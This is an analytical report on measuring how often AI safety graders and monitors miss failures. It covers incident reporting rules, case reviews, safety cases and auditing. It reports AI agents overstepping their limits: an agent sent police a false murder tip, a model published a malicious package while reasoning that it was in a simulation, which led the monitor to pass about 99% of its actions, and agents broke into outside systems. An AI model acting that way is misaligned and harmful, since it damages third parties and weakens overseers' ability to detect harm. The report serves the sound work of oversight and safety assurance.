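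| Missing context | The grader flags the run once it can read the full transcript or the tool logs | Give it that information |
| Misleading context | The grader flags the run once engineers remove the agent's explanations | Score the actions separately |
| New behaviour | The score stays low even with a clear rule and full context | Train on new examples |

In the photograph case, the cause could be missing context, if the customer's instruction came at the start of a long conversation and the grader read only the end.

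The false police tip shows a policy gap, though in the instructions to an agent rather than to a grader. According to Centrum.cz's *Claude si vymyslel svědka vraždy a poslal tip filadelfské policii*, the model had to invent and carry out sample tasks on random websites. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and destructive actions, but did not mention submitting forms. A grader that enforced only those five rules could have applied them correctly and still passed the run.

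Anthropic's September report includes a good test for misleading context. Researchers ran a monitor that reviews transcripts after the event on the one in which Claude Mythos 5 had published the malicious package. The monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions. When the researchers removed the model's written reasoning but kept its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning had repeatedly described the environment as a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless.

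Hiding the reasoning from the monitor would make it miss other failures. In another incident, the same monitor raised a flag only because the model's reasoning described the harm. A developer could score each run twice, with and without the reasoning, and flag it if either score is high, but this would produce more false alarms.

Sometimes the automated check works and people overrule it. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which kept those environments in use longer. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, because retraining the monitor would not have solved this problem.

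The first explanation may also be wrong. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models had said they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had rerun the models from points in the transcripts with altered evidence and concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. Developers should therefore notify victims before the cause is settled and label any early explanation as provisional.

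### Repairing the grader and testing the repair

The 240 misses from the look-back are useful training examples, and it is tempting to add them to the grader's test set too. But a grader can do well on examples it has trained on without having learned to recognise new ones. Suppose the developer retrains the grader and tests it in four ways, with these invented results:

| Test cases | Share that the repaired grader flags |
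| --- | --- |
| The same cases it trained on | 99% |
| Other cases from the look-back, chosen at random | 95% |
| Look-back cases from customers whose data it never trained on | 85% |
| Fresh cases from a random sample of later runs | 60% |

The 95% is too high because one customer's runs may be nearly identical, and a random split puts some of them in training and others in the test. Splitting the data by customer removes this overlap. But the look-back cases still include only those the search program could find, while the fresh cases include kinds it missed.

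The example has about 42 misses of this kind a week. If the repair really caught 99% of them, fewer than one a week would get through, compared with about 17 if it caught 60%.

Adding the cases to a general test set can distort the overall result as well. Suppose the grader catches 900 of 1,000 failures in its standard test. If the developer adds the 240 cases and the repaired grader catches 238 of them, its overall score rises from 90% to about 92%, even if it has improved at nothing else. The old cases are still worth keeping as a separate test, to check that later updates do not make the grader miss them again.

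To show that a repaired grader misses less than 5% of a given kind of failure, the developer must test it on 59 fresh cases, and it must catch every one. The old misses occurred about once in 792 runs that deleted something, so finding 59 by random sampling would take about 47,000 reviews, or 1,600 hours. The search program would find 60 in about three weeks, but they would be the easier cases. If the agent now asks before deleting anything, there may be no fresh cases. The developer would then have to use runs from before that change that were not used in the repair, or ask people who have not seen the training examples to write new cases.

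Engineers should also run the old and new graders on the same ordinary traffic, because training a grader on one kind of failure can make it worse at catching other kinds or cause more false alarms.

### Device corrective action and clinical case reviews

Medical device makers must follow a similar procedure. ISO 13485, the international quality standard that American device rules have incorporated since February 2026, requires them to find the cause of a defect, decide what action to take, and record and carry out that action. They must also check that the change does not make the device less safe, and later review whether it worked.

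Quality engineers distinguish a correction, which fixes the defect they found, from corrective action, which removes its cause. Restoring the customer's photographs is a correction, and giving the grader the full transcript is corrective action. Preventive action deals with problems that have not yet happened. For example, the developer should also repair any other graders that read only the end of long conversations.

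Hospitals use morbidity and mortality conferences to learn from individual cases. Doctors reconstruct what happened to a patient, discuss whether they could have prevented it, and agree on changes without assigning personal blame. In *AI Morbidity and Mortality*, Mui, Sittig and colleagues (2026) propose a version for clinical AI. A clinician first records the tool, the input, the output, what a safe output would have been, and how someone noticed the problem. Investigators then add technical details such as the model version and audit logs. If logs are missing, investigators continue the review and treat the gap as a weakness to fix.

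The group classifies each case by its trigger, its mechanism, its effect on care and the corrective action. In one example, a patient's pill bottle wrongly suggests a daily dose of methotrexate, a drug that many patients should take only weekly. The AI accepts this and recommends a dangerous refill. The proposed remedies include a pharmacist's review and an automatic check of how often the patient takes the drug. The group assigns each action an owner, a deadline and a follow-up plan.

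The four headings would also fit the photograph case. The trigger was an instruction early in a long conversation, the mechanism was a grader that read only its end, the effect was that no one stopped or reviewed the deletion, and the action is to give the grader the full transcript.

There is little evidence for the proposal so far. Two clinicians classified five invented cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but their initials match those of two of the paper's authors. Mui and colleagues call for a prospective evaluation.

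A case conference is better than a quality procedure for working out how people, software and working practices combined to cause a failure, but device rules require stronger proof that the repair worked. A developer could hold a conference for severe or puzzling misses and require a test on fresh cases before closing any of them.

### What developers must report

The main reporting rules differ in what they cover and how quickly a developer must act:

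| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Without undue delay |
| EU Code of Practice, for companies that sign it | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
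| California's SB 53 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights, catastrophic harm, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU also has a separate reporting duty for "high-risk" AI systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine. Centrum.cz points out that no reporting duty automatically applies to a language model outside both groups, so Anthropic's delay over the police tip would not necessarily have broken EU law.

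New York's law creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the rules. Matias and Zhang criticise the law for deciding which models it covers by the money and computing power used to train them. They would prefer criteria that include how independently a system acts and which tools it can use. They also warn that the law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting.

On 9 October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa forms, a new White House unit called the Super Intelligence Force told AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm. (The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.) UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement specified neither penalties nor a way to check compliance. Hoefer reports that the unit then asked Emil Michael, a senior defence official,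 to design a reporting process.

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of advanced agents. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lists some of them, including preserving model weights and test environments for investigators, and checking that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting an agent. The agencies also ask companies to share information about incidents and near-misses.

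National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures, even if no outsider is affected. If an attacker caused an action by planting instructions for the agent, the action counts as instructed and falls outside the definition.

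GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, argues that existing laws leave important gaps. California officials said the Hugging Face incident did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, even though OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

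GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting cover near-misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also wants independent investigations of serious cases, with follow-up to make sure companies carry out repairs. To support this, it calls for better ways to trace an agent to its operator, rules on which data developers must keep, and legal protection for early and candid reports.

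The California decision is strong evidence of a gap. GovAI observed that the public learned of recent incidents from companies, researchers and government evaluators, but this is weaker evidence because a developer can report to a regulator without the public hearing about it.

### Whether these rules cover a high miss rate

Suppose a new attack raises the miss rate in the running example from 10% to 70%, and nobody has traced any harm to the 2,000 additional misses. The developer would probably not have to report this as an incident in California or the EU, because the main triggers require actual harm. SB 53's exception for deceptive models would not apply to users who trick a grader.

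The EU Code of Practice may also cover confirmed misses, because companies that sign it must update their report on a model if they have reason to believe that their grounds for accepting its risks no longer hold. If a company accepted the risks partly because it believed its grader caught 90% of requests for weapons instructions, finding that the grader misses 70% of them should lead to an update.

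The federal practices come closer in that they include near-misses, but they are voluntary and mainly concern training and evaluation. Also, a user deliberately obtaining forbidden output is not a case of an agent acting without instructions. Even GovAI's broader proposal is about events, whereas a high miss rate is a weakness in monitoring that may exist before anyone can identify a particular event.

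US medical device law has a more useful test. A manufacturer must report a malfunction within 30 days if it would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt the first time. A similar rule for graders could require a report when the lower confidence limit on the miss rate for a dangerous type of failure rises above a set level. The rule would also have to require a minimum level of random sampling, since developers could otherwise avoid reporting by not checking for misses.

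## What a surveillance record can support in a safety case

A developer that samples unflagged traffic, collects reports and searches old logs builds a record of how often its grader misses failures. It can use this record in a safety case, a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that safety cases are already common in aviation and nuclear power, and argues that they may also be useful in governing advanced AI. A surveillance record can support strong claims about common failures, but only weak claims about rare, catastrophic ones.

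### How misses contribute to expected harm

For each type of failure:

- expected unflagged harm = usage × failure rate × miss rate × severity

Severity is the average harm from one miss, including misses that do no harm. The total harm is the sum over all failure types. Suppose the 1,000 weekly failures in the running example are all mild, and a severe type also occurs about once a week. The dollar figures are invented, and many harms have no obvious price.

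| | Mild failure | Severe failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations a week | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Failure rate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000,000 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 10% |
| Misses a week | 100 | 0.1 |
| Average harm per miss | $50 | $10,000,000 |
| Expected harm a week | $5,000 | $1,000,000 |

The severe type of failure accounts for one in a thousand misses but 99.5% of the expected harm. If the grader missed every severe failure instead of a tenth of them, expected harm would rise about tenfold, but the overall miss rate would rise only from 10.0% to 10.1%. A safety case therefore needs a separate miss rate for each severe type of failure.

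It also needs a full list of types, because the total omits any type not on the list. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) states that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

The evidence also has to match the stated use. When Williams and colleagues measured misbehaviour in ChatGPT, they left out temporary chats, enterprise customers, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attachments. The rates they found could support a claim about the remaining chats, but not about an agent that edits a company's files.

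Finally, the record has to separate misses from false alarms. For a monitor that decides whether a car should brake, a false alarm means needless braking and a miss may mean a crash. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied records that show when a classifier failed but not how. They found that such records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to use them cautiously.

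### What zero confirmed misses supports

Suppose reviewers read 298,500 unflagged conversations and find no failures. By the rule of three, the week had at most about 100 misses. Those 100 misses would cost $5,000 if all were mild and $1 billion if all were severe, and the sample rules out neither case. The developer may have good reasons to believe severe misses are much rarer than that, but those reasons have to come from other evidence.

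Suppose the severe failure occurs once in 10 million conversations and the grader never recognises it. For a 95% chance of seeing one, reviewers would have to read about 30 million uniformly sampled conversations, equal to three weeks of traffic. At two minutes each, this would take 500 people working full-time for a year. If the grader caught 90% of these failures, reviewers would have to read about 300 million conversations for the same chance of seeing one it missed. These figures assume that every reviewer would recognise the failure.

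A clean record is even weaker evidence if failures come in clusters. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures could, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence. A year of clean samples is poor evidence about attacks invented after that year.

Even a valid 95% limit may leave too much doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, point out that safety claims are rarely certain. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that there is less than one severe miss a week, but thinks there could be 100 a week if that claim is wrong. The 5% doubt alone adds 5 expected misses, or $50 million of expected harm, each week.

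### Littlewood and Strigini's argument

Aircraft makers faced this problem decades earlier, because regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much an assessor can learn from watching software run without failing. If the assessor starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees no failure in time t₀, the chance of no failure in a further time t is

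- t₀ / (t₀ + t)

The chance of a further period t without failure is one half when t equals t₀, the failure-free period already observed. An assessor who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first observe a billion hours without failure, or about 114,000 years. The same formula applies to reviews. After 298,500 clean reviews, the chance that all 9,950,000 unflagged conversations in the next week are clean is about 3%.

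Finding and fixing faults improves reliability, but with diminishing returns. In test data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after the 40th failure and 1,054 after the 130th. The estimate rose 3.6-fold while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later fixes improve reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, which may be worse than the old one.

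In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence. They reject the reading of other authors, who often cite the earlier paper as setting a fixed limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses. They add that cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but that the results are only as good as the "test oracle", the procedure that decides whether each output was correct. When a grader is under surveillance, the reviewers are the oracle.

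A developer is also worse off than an airline because it can count only the conversations that reviewers have read. An airline can count every flight without a crash as a success, since nobody overlooks a plane crash.

### Conservative Bayesian replies

Littlewood and Strigini's formula assumes that the assessor has no prior opinion, but a developer usually has some evidence from before release, such as red-teaming results. Bayesian statistics can combine this evidence with the operating record. However, the assessor normally has to state a complete prior distribution, and when failures are rare, the answer depends heavily on details of that distribution that nobody can justify.

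Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a target failure rate ε and a probability θ that the system already meets it. The method then uses the most pessimistic prior that fits those two numbers. After n trials without failure, the assessor's confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p (where p is above ε) is at least

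- θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The paper applies this to self-driving cars. By classical statistics, a car must drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human driver needs only 69 million miles, while one who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

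For severe misses, let the claim be a rate below 1 in 10 million and the target 1 in a billion:

| Prior confidence that the grader meets the target | Clean reviews needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 52 million |
| 90% | 7.5 million |
| 95% | None |

The method is sound, but its conclusions depend heavily on the prior. Tests on known failures cannot easily justify a prior of 90%, because a grader is likely to miss unknown kinds of failure. No number of clean reviews can support a claim stricter than the target.

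Finding a single failure greatly increases the operating data needed to support a safety claim. For one stricter claim about cars, Zhao and colleagues calculate that the conservative method requires 3.9 billion miles after one death, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard uniform prior.

They also consider a new version of the car, a case that is useful for AI because developers often update models and graders. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, the new version needs no further testing. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million. The last figure exceeds the original 69 million because the assessor's strong prior applied only to the old version.

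*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds a similar limit when a vehicle moves to a new environment. In its example, 200 failure-free scenarios in the new environment give a confidence of 84%. Adding 1,000 from the old environment raises this to about 90%, but more evidence from the old environment barely increases it further.

### Learning from harm already done

Surveillance finds failures after they happen, which may be acceptable for deleted photographs but not for a failure that could kill thousands of people. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) describes a related circular problem, in which developers must resolve their uncertainty about safety before they can justify deploying cars on a large scale, but can resolve it only by deploying them on that scale.

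One option is to deploy in stages. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) observes that regulators certifying a new aircraft need confidence only in its first six months or so, when few are flying. If no failures occur, that record is evidence for flying a larger fleet over the next six months. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if each stage adds only a tenth to the existing failure-free record, even an assessor with no prior opinion would put the chance of completing it without a failure at about 91%.

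A staged release reduces the number of people exposed to a failure, but not the failure's severity. If one conversation could give someone the missing step for a biological weapon, even a small release could cause a catastrophe. For such failures, the safety case has to rest mainly on evidence from before release, such as tests showing that the model lacks the knowledge, or on strict limits on who can use it. Surveillance can show that such an argument was wrong, but finding no failures adds little support for it.

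Harm may come some time after a grader's miss. Someone who obtains weapons instructions could need months to use them, and a developer who found the conversation within days could alert the authorities. But random sampling is unlikely to find it in time. If reviewers read 50,000 of the 9,950,000 unflagged conversations each week, they have a 0.5% chance of reading any particular one. Outside tips and searches aimed at dangerous subjects are more likely to find it.

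### Near misses and milder failures as warnings

Defenders of surveillance can reply that milder failures or near misses usually precede severe failures and give warning of them. This argument holds only if the mild and severe failures share a cause and the relationship between them stays the same when the model, grader or attackers change.

Industrial safety offers a warning against assuming such a link. After an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, the Baker panel investigated the company's safety practices. Injury rates measure personal safety, which concerns accidents such as falls, while process safety concerns explosions and toxic leaks. According to Hopkins (2009), one of the panel's main findings was that companies should not treat measures of personal safety as measures of process safety.

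A developer could misjudge a grader in the same way. If engineers retrained the grader on mild failures, mild misses might fall from 100 a week to 20 while severe misses stayed the same. The number of misses would fall by 80%, but expected harm would fall by only 0.4%.

Near misses are better evidence when they lie on the path to the severe event. CCPS's *Process Safety Metrics*, a guide for the chemical industry, gives near misses their own tier of indicators and includes "challenges to protection layers", occasions when a safeguard had to act. For a grader, the equivalent is a severe model failure that the grader caught. In the example, the grader catches about 47 severe failures a year and misses 5. If the number caught doubled and the miss rate stayed the same, the number missed would have doubled too, and the developer could learn this without waiting for a disaster.

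*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) shows how to estimate risk from such events. Its hypothetical example is an aircraft that uses a camera to steer itself along a runway. One safeguard switches the camera system off when the aircraft strays, and this worked in 24 of 32 tests before deployment. To save time, operators then let the aircraft stray further before the switch-off, and the safeguard fails in 4 of the next 10 operations. The combined record is 30 successes in 42, so the safeguard's estimated reliability falls from 75% to 71%.

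The failures also suggest that runway markings are obscured more often than expected. With both changes, the estimated chance of running off the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. When operators relax the emergency braking as well, it reaches 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the approved level, although no aircraft has left the runway. Denney and Pai call this gradual loosening "practical drift".

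The calculation depends on an explicit model of how the accident happens. Leveson cautions in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators* that indicators based on hazard analysis cover only the causes that the analysis considered. The safeguards may also fail together. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, separately written versions of a program tended to fail on the same difficult inputs, so using several versions improved reliability much less than it would have if the failures had been independent. Similarly, a disguised request that persuades a model to help may also deceive the grader, so multiplying their separate failure rates would underestimate the risk.

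The evidence from AI is mixed. Anthropic's models had broken into outside systems months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, so an earlier search of Anthropic's test logs could have given the industry a warning. This is one example, and warnings are easier to recognise in hindsight. But the share of traffic that Anthropic's weapons classifiers flagged was a poor guide to how easily attackers could get past them.

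A developer could test the link by measuring, at each release, the share of known mild failures and the share of known severe failures that the grader misses. If the two rates often moved in different directions, the rate for mild failures would be useless as a warning.

### Indicators that reopen a safety case

A safety case can become wrong after approval, so the developer should decide in advance which results would require revising it. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators for this. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an SPI as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to revise the argument.

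By this definition, a miss rate on a dashboard is not a safety performance indicator, because it has no threshold and no claim in the safety case depends on it. Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres, a single incident doesn't necessarily disprove the claim, so analysts have to check the fleet's full record.

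A dynamic safety case is one that the developer updates as such measurements arrive. Researchers have proposed dynamic safety cases for frontier AI, aircraft and cars.

Suppose a developer's safety case includes the claim that its grader misses no more than 25% of failures. With 900 failures caught each week, 25% means 300 misses a week. Reviewers read a uniform sample of 600,000 unflagged conversations each quarter, which takes about 38 full-time staff. At 300 misses a week, this sample would contain 18 on average. The developer could commit itself to these rules:

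| Result | Status of the claim | Deadline | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 or fewer misses in the quarter | Supported, with an upper 95% limit of 24% or less | Next quarterly check | None |
| 11 to 25 misses | Neither supported nor refuted | 30 days to collect more evidence | No new features or customers until the claim has support |
| 26 or more misses | Refuted, with a lower 95% limit above 25% | 5 working days to review the safety case | Restriction of the affected features if the review has not justified keeping them |
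| Any confirmed severe miss | Separate claim about severe failures in doubt | 24 hours | Immediate suspension of the affected feature |

If the true miss rate is 10%, the sample will contain about 6 misses on average, and the developer will pass about 96% of the time. The last rule is strict because a severe miss should almost never appear in the sample. If severe misses occurred once in 100 million conversations, the chance of finding one in 600,000 reviews would be 0.6%.

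The second rule matters because a developer could otherwise maintain its claim by reviewing too little to refute it. The restriction in the third rule should take effect automatically when the deadline passes, so the developer gains nothing by delaying the review. A signal from a sequential test should also reopen the case, without waiting for the end of the quarter.

### Who should hold the data and review the sample

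A developer has an incentive to find few misses, especially if finding 26 would force it to restrict a product. It can reduce the number without lying, by writing a narrow policy, leaving difficult traffic out of the sampling frame or telling reviewers to pass doubtful cases. If that instruction cut the share of failures that reviewers recognise from 80% to 40%, the number of confirmed misses would halve.

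The developer could have its own staff review the sample. They know the product and already have access to confidential data, but they depend on the company for pay and promotion. An outside auditor is more independent, though less so if the developer chooses and pays it. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and charge the developer a fee.

Handing all the logs to an outside body would create new risks to users' privacy and could spread dangerous material, so it makes sense for the developer to keep the logs and for the auditor to control the sample:

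1. The developer gives the auditor a fixed list of conversation identifiers and grader scores, without the text.
2. The auditor compares the number of conversations with independent traffic or billing records, then draws the sample at random.
3. The auditor adds known failures to the review queue without telling the developer which they are.
4. Reviewers judge the sample on the developer's own secure systems, under a version of the policy that the auditor has on file.
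5. The auditor publishes the number of misses, the share of known failures that reviewers recognised and the share of traffic the sample covered.

Fixing the list first prevents the developer from removing awkward conversations after learning which ones the auditor selected. The auditor's staff should also reread some conversations, preferably from the top-scoring 1%, where 10,000 conversations should contain about 8 misses. If the developer's reviewers had passed all 8, the auditor would have strong grounds for rejecting their results.

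Outside auditors could also compare developers, which no developer can do alone. In a 2011 retrospective, Littlewood and Strigini regretted how little evidence the software industry had collected about which safety methods work, and called for ways to counter commercial incentives for secrecy. Auditors who used the same definitions at several companies could report which kinds of grader miss the most failures.

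Some disagreements about the policy will remain. If the auditor and the developer agree on 6 misses in a quarter and dispute another 5, the claim is supported at 6 misses but not at 11. The auditor should publish both figures, and the stricter consequence should apply until the dispute is settled.
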